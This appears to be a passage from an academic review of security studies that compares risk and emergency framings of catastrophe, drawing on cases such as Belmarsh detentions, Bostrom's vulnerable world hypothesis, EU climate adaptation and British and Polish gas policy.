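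Cremer and Kemp answer the claim that technology can't be stopped with the example of a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have limited further research. The example is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since armies may have given up little that they wanted. As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose a fuller analysis of risk that includes vulnerability, exposure, the dangers of the response and the forces that drive all of these.

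A technical solution can address a threat rather than evade it. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry developed substitutes. This didn't require people to give up refrigerators or replace capitalism. Whether clean energy can solve the climate problem in the same way is partly a factual question, and a critic can't answer it just by pointing out that the solution is technical.

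Studying risk can also reveal political causes. In 2023, two dams above the Libyan city of Derna collapsed after unusually heavy rain. In *At the crossroads*, a forum by Austin, Chandler and colleagues, Marwa Daoudy puts the number of deaths at more than 20,000. She argues that proper maintenance would have prevented the disaster and blames the parties to Libya's civil conflict for neglecting the dams. Asking why people below the dams were so vulnerable leads to the question of who should have maintained the dams, which an engineer might miss by concluding only that the city needed stronger ones.

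Beck expected risk to cause disputes of this kind, because people would fight over the distribution of harm as they had long fought over the distribution of wealth. A company may profit from a chemical plant while people living nearby bear most of the danger. Those residents can use information about who gains and who might die to argue their case, but officials hide the conflict if they publish only the average risk to the national population.

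### From preventing climate change to preparing for it

Oels bases her account on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, which concerns how authorities make a problem governable and shape people's behavior. She distinguishes risk management by probability from risk management through contingency. In the first, scientists estimate how likely various losses are, and governments try to keep the danger tolerable. In the second, officials assume they can't predict the next shock, so they try to help people cope with whatever happens.

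A government that relies on probability might build a dyke high enough for the worst flood in a century. One that prepares for contingency might also make sure villagers have radios, boats and more than one way to earn a living. It expects some uncertainty to remain however much data it collects, whereas the first government responds to uncertainty by collecting more.

Oels traces how international climate policy changed between 1988 and 2010. At first it focused mainly on reducing emissions. Adaptation gained importance after 2001, when the IPCC reported that the climate had already changed and published detailed projections for each region. From 2003, and more widely from 2007, security planners began to assume that governments would miss the 2 °C target. One report Oels discusses advised governments to aim for less than 2 °C, budget for 3 to 4 °C and make contingency plans for 5 to 7 °C.

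She concludes that security language affected policy by encouraging defence, migration and development officials to prepare for a hotter world, but that it did not produce emergency cuts in emissions. In Michael Brzoska's review of 24 national security strategies, for example, two-thirds acknowledged climate change as a threat and recommended more capacity to manage disasters.

The emphasis changed, but Oels finds that calculation still dominated mitigation and most adaptation projects. Preparing for 3 °C of warming doesn't mean accepting it, but adaptation and mitigation can compete for money and attention. In the 1990s, some people feared that talk of adaptation would weaken the case for cutting emissions.

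### Resilience as self-reliance

Preparing for contingency becomes offloading when governments leave communities to protect themselves without giving them the means. Oels notes that the World Bank and the UN Development Programme recommended building resilience in households and communities, which makes people there responsible for managing their own risks. Methmann and Rothe quote a World Bank example from Mozambique, where people along the Búzi River use radios to warn downstream communities about floods. This is a sensible and probably cheap way to save lives, and it would be unfair only if others used it as an excuse to do nothing more.

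Jonathan Joseph argued in a 2013 article that resilience fits neoliberal government, in which the state steers from a distance and expects individuals to be prepared and adaptable. Brad Evans and Julian Reid went further in *Resilient Life* (2014), arguing that resilience teaches people to accept danger as permanent and adapt to the world instead of trying to change it.

The record of adaptation funding partly supports these critics. By June 2009, industrialized countries had pledged 352.5 million dollars for adaptation projects in developing countries, and co-financing added 1.38 billion. Oels also reports the climate convention's estimate that poor countries would need 28 to 59 billion dollars a year by 2030. The pledges and co-financing together came to about 6 per cent of the lower figure for a single year.

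Not all resilience works this way, though. A national food reserve makes people more resilient, but the state pays for it, and people don't have to store their own grain. Some of the adaptation work that Oels discusses begins with the question of why certain groups are more vulnerable than others, and recommends reducing poverty, protecting common property and strengthening collective action. People who own their land, have savings and belong to a strong local organization may be better able both to survive a drought and to protest against a government that ignores it.

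Evans and Reid are right that adapting to a danger can make people resigned to it, but they need evidence that it usually does. A village that installs a flood alarm can still sue the company that cut down the forest upstream. The practical questions are whether residents have a say in the plan, who pays for it, and whether residents keep their claims against those who caused the danger.

### Emergency language also closes debate

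Critics who want to bring catastrophe back into politics can't do so simply by replacing risk management with emergency. As Oels recounts in *Climate security as governmentality* (2013), the geographer Erik Swyngedouw argues that apocalyptic language presents all of humanity as victims and carbon dioxide as the enemy, and so hides conflicts of interest between people and leaves the capitalist economy unquestioned. Swyngedouw thus blames the language of catastrophe for recasting a political problem as a technical one, which is what critics accuse risk management of doing.

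In a 2019 essay, the geographer Mike Hulme made a related objection to declarations of a climate emergency. He warned that deadlines and emergency language could narrow the range of goals and policies people will consider. If people believe that only ten years remain to save the world, asking how a policy will affect food prices may seem like a waste of time.

Cremer and Kemp are especially worried about the powers that governments gain in an emergency. Forty-five days after the September 11 attacks, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which permitted the government to detain migrants indefinitely without criminal prosecution. The fear of a sudden nuclear war also helped to justify giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A risk agency takes some decisions away from the public, but there is usually time to challenge them.

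Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster. This counts against the assumption that suspending normal politics makes people safer, though it doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths. Countries with weak public services, for example, might both write more emergency provisions into their laws and cope worse with disasters.

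Abolishing a risk programme may also lead to inaction and silence instead of a better debate. In the introduction to Austin and colleagues' forum, Delf Rothe observes that scholars used to worry that treating climate problems as security issues would bring them too much of the wrong kind of attention. He also sees a trend of people ignoring, downplaying or denying the consequences of climate change.

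### Cremer and Kemp's democratic procedures

Cremer and Kemp argue that societies should decide democratically which extreme risks to take. In a democracy, as they define it, a large and diverse group of people has equal power, deliberates and then combines its preferences, for example by majority vote. They want researchers to put policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then seek approval from a wider group of citizens.

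They also propose that researchers study the causes and likelihood of global catastrophes and human extinction separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which futures are desirable. They accept that risk analysis can never be entirely free of values, so they want researchers to state their assumptions openly. They also want the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs.

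One argument for democratic control is that everyone has a stake in humanity's future. Another is that it can prevent experts from using abstract calculations to justify terrible actions. Ordinary citizens are unlikely to approve sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a magnificent future.

They also argue that diverse groups make better judgements, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers did better than groups of the best individuals. But Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution. Diversity may help a group find the cheapest way to store grain, but the model can't show that a diverse group will correctly decide how much present hardship to accept for the sake of future generations, because people disagree about the goal.

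Assemblies have practical limits too. Someone has to choose the question and the experts who brief the members, and people in other countries may bear the consequences without a vote. Governments can also ignore or weaken an assembly's recommendations. In 2020, a French convention of 150 citizens drawn by lot proposed making ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime, but parliament created a weaker offence the following year.

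These procedures deal mainly with delegation. They let citizens decide what level of harm is tolerable and how to weigh different losses, while scientists estimate the losses. They don't guarantee that citizens will look for structural causes or protect those most at risk. For example, a majority living on high ground could deliberate carefully and still vote to give people by the river no flood protection beyond leaflets.

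### How much of the objection applies to risk framing itself

Delegation has the closest connection to risk framing, because riskification directs attention to conditions that only specialists may be able to detect, such as the concentration of a gas or the weakness of a power grid, and the resulting programmes need permanent staff. The approach therefore requires some dependence on experts, but they need not also decide how much harm is acceptable. When they do, it is usually because politicians have left the decision to them or because nobody has made the assumptions public.

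Catastrophes are treated as technical problems mostly because of how institutions use the concept of risk. Corry's concept of constitutive causes covers debt, land ownership and neglected dams as well as emissions and weak concrete. An agency that can buy pumps but can't change property law will tend to describe flooding as a shortage of pumps. The remedy is to give someone the authority to deal with the other causes.

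Offloading also depends mainly on institutions, although risk framing makes it easier. Under riskification, officials try to change the thing in danger as well as its surroundings, which gives them a reason to ask threatened people to adapt. But riskification doesn't determine who pays or who remains liable for the damage. A government can pay to raise houses above the flood line and then recover the cost from developers upstream.

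## The objection that risk and emergency cannot be kept apart

Corry expects arguments about risk to lead mostly to lasting precautions, and arguments about existential threats to lead to emergency measures. Some critics reply that risk reasoning can also justify detention without trial, mass surveillance and war. If they are right, a government can't avoid the dangers of emergency politics just by presenting a catastrophe as a risk.

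### From uncertainty to action against suspects

Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, ask what governments do when they want to manage a danger that they can't calculate. After September 11, officials described terrorism as a danger with what the article calls a "double infinity": the damage might be limitless, and no amount of data would remove the uncertainty. Beck thought that authorities could only pretend to control such dangers. Aradau and van Munster are more interested in what the attempt at control involves. They find that governments kept their older methods, such as insurance and profiling, and added a precautionary approach with four principles:

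- **Serious and irreversible damage:** no payment could make up for the harm.
- **Worst case:** officials plan for the worst outcome they can imagine.
- **Zero risk:** no remaining chance of the harm is acceptable.
- **Reversed burden of proof:** the suspected source of harm has to show that it is harmless.

An insurer tolerates some losses because it can pay for them. If a loss would be beyond repair, officials may decide that they can't tolerate any chance of it. They also can't wait for proof, because the proof might be the attack itself. So they act on suspicion, and the suspect has to dispel it. Environmental regulators sometimes require a chemical company to dispel suspicions about its product, but the company can at least test the product, whereas no test could show that a prisoner will never plant a bomb.

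Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial from 2001, many of them in Belmarsh prison. In Aradau and van Munster's account, it hardly mattered whether the evidence was substantial or as slight as a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. Surveillance grew for a related reason. Profiling singles out groups that seem more dangerous than others, but an official report on the London bombings of July 2005 found nothing that had marked out the four bombers beforehand. If anyone could be a terrorist, officials have a reason to watch everyone, and Aradau and van Munster interpret biometric checks and identity cards as ways of doing so.

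They also include the invasion of Iraq, a standard example of securitization. In a 2004 speech, Blair admitted that intelligence has limits and asked whether people would rather he act on it and be wrong, or do nothing and hope for the best. Critics who pointed to the weak evidence had trouble answering this, because he was treating uncertainty as a reason to act.

Aradau and van Munster conclude that exceptional decisions and daily routines coexist in the same system. That seems right, but they don't show that precaution produced the exceptional decisions. Britain interned suspects in Northern Ireland in 1971, before precaution became a common principle of policy. The zero-risk rule is also stricter than the Rio Declaration, which requires only cost-effective measures. A consistent supporter of precaution would have to count the harm that security measures do, which can be as irreversible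 as the harm they are meant to prevent. Two weeks after the London bombings, for example, police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

The law behind the Belmarsh detentions also partly supports Corry. To hold the suspects, the British government had to declare a public emergency threatening the life of the nation, which is very close to the Copenhagen School's existential threat. Risk reasoning helped officials decide whom to detain, but their power to detain came from the claim of an emergency. In December 2004, the country's highest court ruled that the detentions were incompatible with human rights law.

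### Exceptional measures against uncertain dangers

International relations scholar William Clapton argued in 2020 that researchers should stop using the division between exceptional and routine measures to tell security from risk, because governments can respond to risks with exceptional measures too. His cases are the travel ban and the border-wall emergency declaration from Donald Trump's first term.

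In January 2017, Trump barred citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days. The order rested on the possibility that some traveller might be planning an attack, and on officials' supposed inability to tell which one. The effect was drastic, since people with valid visas were stranded at airports, and a later version of the ban had no fixed end date. Yet Trump imposed the original ban under an immigration law from 1952, without declaring an emergency.

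The border wall was almost the reverse, because Trump used an emergency power to pay for a structure that could stand for decades. Congress had given him $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he wanted for barriers on the Mexican border. In February 2019, he declared a national emergency, which let him take up to $3.6 billion from military construction projects. "I didn't need to do this," he told reporters, explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster.

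Clapton would still separate security from risk, but by certainty and time. A security threat is a danger that people present as known and already present or about to arrive. A risk is a danger that they present as uncertain and in the future. How a government responds is then a separate question, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Routine measures | Exceptional measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known, immediate danger | Police arrest a gang on its way to rob a bank | A government imposes martial law as an army invades |
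| Uncertain, future danger | Airports screen every passenger | A government bars the citizens of whole countries |

This approach usefully lets researchers classify an argument before they look at the policy. But certainty and immediacy don't always go together. An asteroid could be on a confirmed course to hit the Earth in 30 years, and a telephoned warning that a bomb is about to go off may be a hoax. Politicians also mix the two. Trump described the situation at the border as an invasion already under way, which by Clapton's test sounds more like a threat than a risk.

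### Dangerous people and dangerous conditions

Corry can answer many of these examples with his distinction between direct and constitutive causes. The travel ban and the Belmarsh detentions targeted people who might inflict the harm themselves, and a potential attacker counts as a direct cause even if that attacker may not exist. Corry could therefore describe these measures as securitization under uncertainty. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "risk", which Clapton uses for uncertain future harm and Aradau and van Munster use for a way of governing the future.

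Afghanistan is a harder case for the distinction between risk and emergency. Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones, who study the politics of security across borders, cite it as a case in which managing risk involved war. The invasion of 2001 was aimed at al-Qaeda, but Western troops stayed for almost 20 years, partly to help build a government and an army that could keep the country from sheltering terrorists again. This was long-term work on background conditions, as Corry would expect of riskification, yet it relied on air strikes, night raids and imprisonment without trial.

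Corry could reply that the Taliban gave the occupying forces an enemy throughout. But those forces fought the Taliban partly because their return to power might create dangerous conditions. The case suggests that it matters where such conditions are. A government trying to reduce its own country's vulnerability usually has to persuade its own voters and taxpayers. If it blames conditions in another country, it may try to change them by force, and the people living there have no vote.

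### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The same problem arises with human survival. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

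Bostrom imagines, for example, that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If even one person in a million would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

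- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving the most serious problems of cooperation between states.
- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

All three are constitutive causes in Corry's sense. Bostrom names no particular enemy and declares no emergency, so his argument begins much like a case of riskification.

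He then considers four ways to make such a world safe. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose 100,000 people are willing to use a black-ball technology, and the number needed to devastate civilization is anywhere from one to 100,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would lower the chance of devastation by only about 6 per cent (log 2 ÷ 5), because 50,000 people would still be enough in most cases.

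That leaves extremely effective policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, every country would have to control its citizens with near-perfect reliability. A state that refused in order to protect its citizens' privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists, and an effective global institution could compel it to comply.

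A published discovery could leave a government only days or hours to respond, so the government might not be able to wait for the danger to become visible. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly on standby. Such a system would be permanent, like risk management, and would have greater powers than most emergency decrees provide. This combination is why Hobson and Corry warned of security without limits.

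Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers its possible truth one reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against other reasons, and does not recommend these measures outright. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots, that a world government could fall permanently under a bad ideology, and that even a system on standby creates a danger of "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests that it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

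A comment on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says that critics often misread Bostrom, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. His claim is conditional, but the comment states the condition too narrowly. Bostrom also argues that civilization would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction.

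His other scenarios show that concern with conditions doesn't always lead to surveillance. In one, the climate is far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is. Governments would need a way to make every country cut emissions but wouldn't have to watch every citizen, because dangerous concentrations build up slowly and governments can penalize polluters afterwards. In his argument, surveillance becomes necessary when almost anyone could quickly cause a disaster that nobody could undo. Each person is then a possible direct cause of catastrophe, so Corry's distinction gives little protection against emergency politics.

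### Reasons to keep two concepts

Wæver has insisted that security and risk should remain separate concepts, even though officials often combine them. In *Politics, security, theory* (2011), he asks what systematic political effects a theory has on the work people do with it. One reason to agree with him is that counting every precaution as security would make it harder to notice when someone gains the power to break normal rules.

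In Vuori's account, securitization theory concerns a sudden or gradual change in an issue's status that creates, transfers or removes rights, responsibilities and authorizations. By this standard, the Belmarsh detentions were clearly securitization, since the state gained a power to imprison people and the suspects lost their right to a trial. A campaign that only makes people more afraid of terrorism doesn't qualify.

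Defenders can also treat securitization and riskification as ideal types, the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified models that real cases match only in part. No economy is entirely planned or entirely left to the market, but the two models still help economists describe real economies. This defence is reasonable as long as its supporters can say what would make them give up the models. Otherwise they could dismiss every awkward case as a mixture.

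One way to deal with mixed cases is to place security and risk on a continuum, as von Lucke and colleagues do. This works well for cases that are moderate in every respect, such as a fairly urgent danger that calls for fairly unusual measures, but less well for the travel ban. The ban combined a drastic measure, which is typical of security, with an uncertain danger and an open-ended policy, which are typical of risk. Placing it in the middle of the continuum would hide that combination.

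*Translations of Security* (Berling, Gad and colleagues, 2022), which Wæver co-wrote, accepts that the two concepts have distinct histories but doesn't begin by deciding which logic a case belongs to. Instead, it studies "translation zones", where people with different ideas about a danger meet and negotiate what it means. This approach draws partly on the historian Peter Galison, who described how engineers and scientists from different disciplines cooperated without sharing a theory.

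The opening example is the press conference of 11 March 2020 at which the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced a two-week lockdown. A doctor, the head of the health authority, the head of the national police and a senior diplomat were also at the lecterns. Each helped to interpret the danger and how to handle it, and government agencies, companies and citizens then had to turn the message into daily practice. Frederiksen's speech looks like a classic securitization, with an existential threat and emergency measures, but a researcher who studied only the speech would miss most of this other work.

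Berling and colleagues also criticize research, including a later book by Aradau and van Munster, that finds the same logic of governing possible futures wherever calculation fails. They doubt that a single logic stays so constant across different settings. Their own framework has the opposite weakness of leaving open what will happen when concepts meet, so it can describe almost any outcome but doesn't predict which arguments will lead to emergency powers. They present it as a way of observing, from which a theory might later develop. The framework also somewhat supports keeping risk and security separate, because people can't translate one into the other if the two already mean the same thing.

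### Mixed cases and counterexamples

A case that mixes risk and emergency doesn't refute the distinction between them. A speech can contain both kinds of argument, an emergency can leave behind a permanent agency, and a health ministry can prepare vaccines while the police enforce a quarantine. The climate documents that Methmann and Rothe studied, which joined apocalyptic language to modest policies, don't refute the distinction on their own either.

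The distinction would be harder to defend if trained researchers, reading the same speeches, could not agree on whether the speakers were describing direct threats or background conditions. It would also fail as a guide to policy if threat and risk arguments led to the same kinds of measures. Suppose researchers collect 100 cases in which an audience accepted a threat argument and 100 in which it accepted a risk argument. If exceptional measures followed in 60 of the threat cases and 10 of the risk cases, the distinction would be useful despite those 10 risk cases. If they followed in 35 of each, the distinction would not help us predict when to expect emergency powers.

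Researchers would have to classify the arguments before looking at the measures, and follow programmes for many years. If flood agencies and disease-monitoring systems regularly acquired powers to detain people or seize property without anyone claiming an existential threat, that would be strong evidence against Corry's argument, even if the original speeches were easy to classify.

The critics' examples can't settle whether risk and emergency can be kept apart, because the critics chose cases in which governments had already taken drastic measures. Such cases show that arguments about risk can accompany emergency measures, but not how often they do. To find that out, researchers would also have to count the many risk programmes that led only to modest measures, such as building codes or grain reserves.

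## Does the framing change the policy? Evidence from climate adaptation and gas supply

Few researchers have tested Corry's expectations about threat and risk language across many cases. Two studies come fairly close, one of how the United Nations and the European Union plan for a warmer climate, and the other of how Britain and Poland secured their gas. In both, language and policy roughly match, but it is much harder to tell whether the language produced the policy.

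### Fifty years of documents on climate adaptation

Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, studied how the UN and the EU came to deal with adaptation. They collected 388 documents from 1972 to 2023, 219 from the UN and 169 from the EU. The documents range from leaders' speeches to administrative guidance, and more than 70 of the UN documents record decisions of the climate convention's conferences.

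They searched these documents for the stem "adapt" and for words associated with threats or risks. They coded each relevant paragraph by hand as using threat or risk language, ignored paragraphs with neither, and judged which kind was more common in each document. Between March 2021 and September 2022, they also interviewed 11 officials, four from the UN and seven from the EU, partly to check what they had found in the texts.

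Morsut and Rhinard treat threat and risk as two ends of a spectrum and use three indicators to tell them apart:

| Indicator | Sign of a threat approach | Sign of a risk approach |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Existential danger, dramatic images and calls for immediate action | Vulnerabilities that need continuing assessment and management |
| Authority | High-level leaders, often with military resources | Scientists and people close to them |
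| Tools | Military instruments | Models, guidelines and assessment matrices |

Risk language dominated in both organizations. At the UN, only a small group of experts paid much attention to adaptation in the early 1980s, while diplomats concentrated on emissions. Interest in adaptation grew late in the decade, as experts came to believe emissions cuts would fall short. The IPCC published technical guidelines for assessing impacts and adaptation in 1994, and the UN Environment Programme followed with a handbook in 1998. At a high-level UN event in 2007, leaders discussed climate change as a "growing and existential risk" that required risk management. So people who think survival is at stake may still ask for risk management rather than emergency powers.

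The EU started later, and its first major statement on climate change, in 2005, mentioned adaptation only in passing. In 2007 and 2008, EU officials began to use both threat language, calling for extraordinary action, and risk language, calling for long-term strategies. By 2013, when member governments approved the first EU adaptation strategy, risk language was clearly more common. Threat language returned in 2018, when officials reviewing the strategy worried about migration and insecurity beyond Europe's borders, but it had declined again by the second strategy in 2021.

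The graphs of these trends use ten-year rolling averages, which makes turning points hard to date. If threat references jumped from none to ten a year in 2007 and stayed there, an average of the latest ten years would be one in 2007 and wouldn't reach ten until 2016.

The coding also can't show how much adaptation policy was neither securitization nor riskification. If a report contains ten paragraphs of risk language, one of threat language and 200 of neither, Morsut and Rhinard's method classifies it as mainly risk-oriented, although most of it may be ordinary administration.

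Findings also depend on which documents are studied. *Climate Change as a Threat to Security* (2026), by the environmental organization Germanwatch, examines security, foreign policy and defence strategies, along with climate risk assessments, from Germany, Britain, Norway, the Philippines, Kenya and Vanuatu. It reports that national security was the main perspective and that governments often described climate change as an existential threat. This is compatible with Morsut and Rhinard's finding, because defence ministries and adaptation agencies have different jobs and can be expected to write differently about the same danger.

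### How the UN and the EU influenced each other

Morsut and Rhinard argue that the UN's acceptance of a risk approach in 2007 helped start the EU's work on adaptation. The same scientists and officials attended both organizations' conferences, and a 2007 European Commission paper repeated UN language about resilience and growing climate risks. The Commission's 2013 proposal for an adaptation strategy adopted almost all of the approach the IPCC had recommended a year earlier. One EU official confirmed in an interview that colleagues used UN texts, especially IPCC reports, because the process behind them was sound and all the parties had agreed to them.

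The influence also ran the other way. In 2008, the EU's foreign policy chief and the Commission called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning it makes other dangers worse. The EU repeated this view in a contribution to a UN report in 2009, and its diplomats returned to describing climate change as a threat in 2013. Morsut and Rhinard find some similar language in later UN documents. Another EU official described a "feedback loop" in which member states raise an issue at the UN and it then comes back to the EU.

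The evidence that the UN influenced the EU is strong, since the timing, shared experts, repeated phrases and interviews all support it. But European governments belong to the UN and help approve IPCC summaries, so they were partly borrowing ideas they had already accepted. The evidence for influence in the other direction is weaker. Threat language was much less common in both organizations, and UN officials could have picked it up elsewhere, such as from small island states, which had pressed the UN early on to deal with adaptation.

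### Matching language and tools

Morsut and Rhinard ask whether the way an organization presents climate change shapes its adaptation policy. But their third indicator counts policy tools as signs of a risk approach. If researchers classify an agency as risk-oriented partly because it uses assessment matrices, they can't then use the same matrices as evidence that a risk orientation led to risk management.

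However, the indicators for language and for tools can be separated. At the UN, risk language became common in the late 1980s, several years before the 1994 guidelines, as we would expect if the language helped produce the tools. But many of the same experts wrote both the early reports and the guidelines, and they may have used risk language because they already intended to build such tools.

The EU's threat language provides a better test, because it came and went. It appeared in 2008 and returned in 2013 and 2018. Morsut and Rhinard attribute the 2013 episode mainly to the EU's diplomatic service, which was temporarily involved in the debate. If language had a strong effect on policy, these episodes should have changed the adaptation tools in some way, but officials kept refining the same kinds of risk assessment throughout. A weaker effect is still possible, because the episodes were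 short and the threat language was never dominant.

Risk language also suits adaptation. A city that expects higher seas can raise its defences, move its power stations or restrict building on the coast, but it has no attacker to repel. Nearly all of these measures are long-term, whatever officials call the danger. The topic can therefore determine both the language and the measures, which can make framing seem to have more influence on policy than it does.

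Suppose researchers study 100 adaptation programmes and 100 counter-terrorism programmes. Officials call 90 of the adaptation programmes responses to a risk, and 90 of the counter-terrorism programmes responses to a threat. Exceptional measures follow in 10 per cent of the adaptation programmes and 60 per cent of the counter-terrorism programmes, whichever term officials use.

| Programmes with exceptional measures | Described as a risk | Described as a threat |
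|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Counter-terrorism | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Both together | 15 of 100 (15%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Threat language has no effect in this example, but someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it makes exceptional measures almost four times as likely. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to compare cases in which the same kind of danger is described differently.

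### Gas supply in Britain and Poland

In *European Energy Union?* (2017), Andrew Judge and Tomas Maltby compare how Britain and Poland dealt with gas supply security from 2006 to 2015. Both countries belonged to the EU and followed the disputes between Russia and Ukraine that interrupted gas deliveries to Europe in January 2006 and January 2009. British governments mostly described gas supply as a risk to be managed, while Polish governments described dependence on Russia as a threat.

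Britain became a net importer of gas in 2004 as North Sea production declined. Its governments worried about interruptions and sudden price rises, and wanted companies to guard against both by buying from many suppliers over many routes. Companies built pipelines from Norway and the Netherlands and terminals for liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship. Ministers and the regulator set the rules but left most investment to the market. In 2013, the government decided against subsidizing extra gas storage.

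Poland bought most of its imported gas from Russia. In 2006 its defence minister, Radosław Sikorski, compared the planned Nord Stream pipeline between Russia and Germany with the 1939 pact in which the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany agreed to divide Poland. The government decided to have a state-owned company build a terminal for liquefied gas at Świnoujście on the Baltic coast. Parliament passed a special law in 2009 to speed up construction, and the first tanker arrived in December 2015. Gas importers also had to keep reserves.

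This only partly fits Corry's expectations. The special law was a mildly exceptional measure, but a gas terminal is a lasting change to the conditions that made Poland vulnerable, which is closer to riskification. Both governments wanted more sources of gas, and their policies differed most clearly in how much the state did itself. Although Poland's government described Russia as a threat, it agreed in 2010 to buy more Russian gas because it still had few alternatives.

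How each country organized its energy industry could explain both the language and the measures. Britain had privatized its gas monopoly in 1986 and later opened the market to competition. Its officials were used to thinking about prices and probabilities, and they had no state gas company they could order to build a terminal. In Poland, the state controlled the main importer and the pipeline operator, so ministers could treat gas as part of foreign policy and act through state companies. If this explanation is right, British officials would have relied on the market even if they had spoken of threats.

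The two countries also faced different dangers. Britain had its own gas, a long coastline and friendly neighbours with gas to sell. Poland depended on pipelines from the east that its planners had laid out when it was in the Soviet bloc. Polish leaders may have spoken of a threat because they had more reason to fear one.

Comparing each country with itself over time helps because its geography stays the same. In 2001, a Polish government signed a large contract for Norwegian gas, and its successor abandoned the deal two years later. State control and dependence on Russia had hardly changed, so neither can explain the reversal. Britain's energy market was still largely private when the government capped household prices in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so market-led governance doesn't prevent emergency measures. But the danger and the language changed at about the same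 time in 2022, so it is hard to say how much the language contributed to the policy.

Gas is also a poor model for a global catastrophe. A serious shortage can close factories and endanger people in cold homes, but it doesn't threaten humanity. There is often an identifiable supplier who can cut off the gas, and a country with enough money can end its dependence within ten or fifteen years by building alternatives. Even a clear result for gas might not apply to climate change or a pandemic.

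### Four national climate debates

Von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann sort climate language by the kind of danger and by who or what needs protection. They used this scheme to compare the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey. In *Klimakämpfe*, they explain that they chose two pairs of countries with similar levels of wealth. In 2010, income per person was 47,200 dollars in the United States and 35,700 in Germany, and about 12,900 in Mexico and 12,300 in Turkey.

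Each pair contained one leader and one laggard in climate policy. From 2008 to 2013, Germany and Mexico ranked in the top ten of a climate policy index, while the United States and Turkey shared 52nd place. Exposure to climate damage didn't explain the difference either, since Germany and the United States ranked similarly for climate risk. The team therefore looked at how people in each country talked about climate change. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which funded the work, published the main results in *Die Versicherheitlichung von Klimawandel*.

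| Country | Main way of presenting climate change | Associated policy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Threat to the state and its territory | Adaptation in the defence sector |
| Germany | Threat to individual people | Emissions cuts, foreign policy and development aid |
| Mexico | Risk to individual people, with less intense security language | Ambitious climate policy |
| Turkey | No successful securitization | Little climate policy, with more emphasis on growth and energy supply |

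Von Lucke and colleagues conclude that the form of securitization seems to influence whether a country concentrates on the causes of climate change or on its consequences. But the results give little support to the idea that the choice between threat and risk language matters most. Americans and Germans both spoke mainly of threats, but their policies differed. Mexicans spoke of risks, yet Mexico and Germany both had ambitious climate policies. The German and Mexican debates differed from the American one in their referent object, which was individual people in Germany and Mexico but the state in the United States.

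Mexico is also the only clear candidate for a risk framing, but the researchers' accounts of it differ. The DFG summary says that a less intense securitization contributed to climate policy there, along with a debate that treated climate change as an environmental problem. The University of Tübingen's *ClimaSec Working Paper Series*, which presents the project's earlier papers, describes attempts to securitize climate change in Mexico that "eventually failed". If they failed, ordinary environmental politics may explain most of the country's climate policy.

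The best evidence that framing has some effect comes from the United States. According to the University of Tübingen series, von Lucke traced how a few think tanks and individuals successfully presented climate change as a threat to national security. Defence and intelligence planners then began to take it into account. This is stronger evidence than a simple match between language and policy because we can see who made the argument and who acted on it. But campaigners may have adopted security language because the armed forces were among the few institutions able to act. Congress repeatedly failed to pass limits on greenhouse gases, while the Pentagon could study flooded naval bases under its existing authority.

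### Language that follows the policy

British security strategies show more directly that officials may choose their language to suit decisions they have already made. Hammerstad and Boas (2015), in *National security risks*, studied strategies and related government documents from 1998 to 2011. They associated threat with words such as "enemy", "urgency" and "defence", and risk with words such as "uncertainty", "mitigation" and "resilience". They found that officials used risk language mainly for four purposes:

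- discussing uncertain future dangers
- discussing distant conflicts
- encouraging preparedness
- justifying spending cuts

The last of these became prominent after the financial crisis. The government elected in 2010 wanted to reduce the budget deficit, and its security strategy ranked dangers in three tiers by likelihood and impact. Hammerstad and Boas argue that the ranking made defence cuts look scientific. The government had decided to save money before it produced the ranking, so risk language can't have caused that decision, but it may have affected which programmes lost funding.

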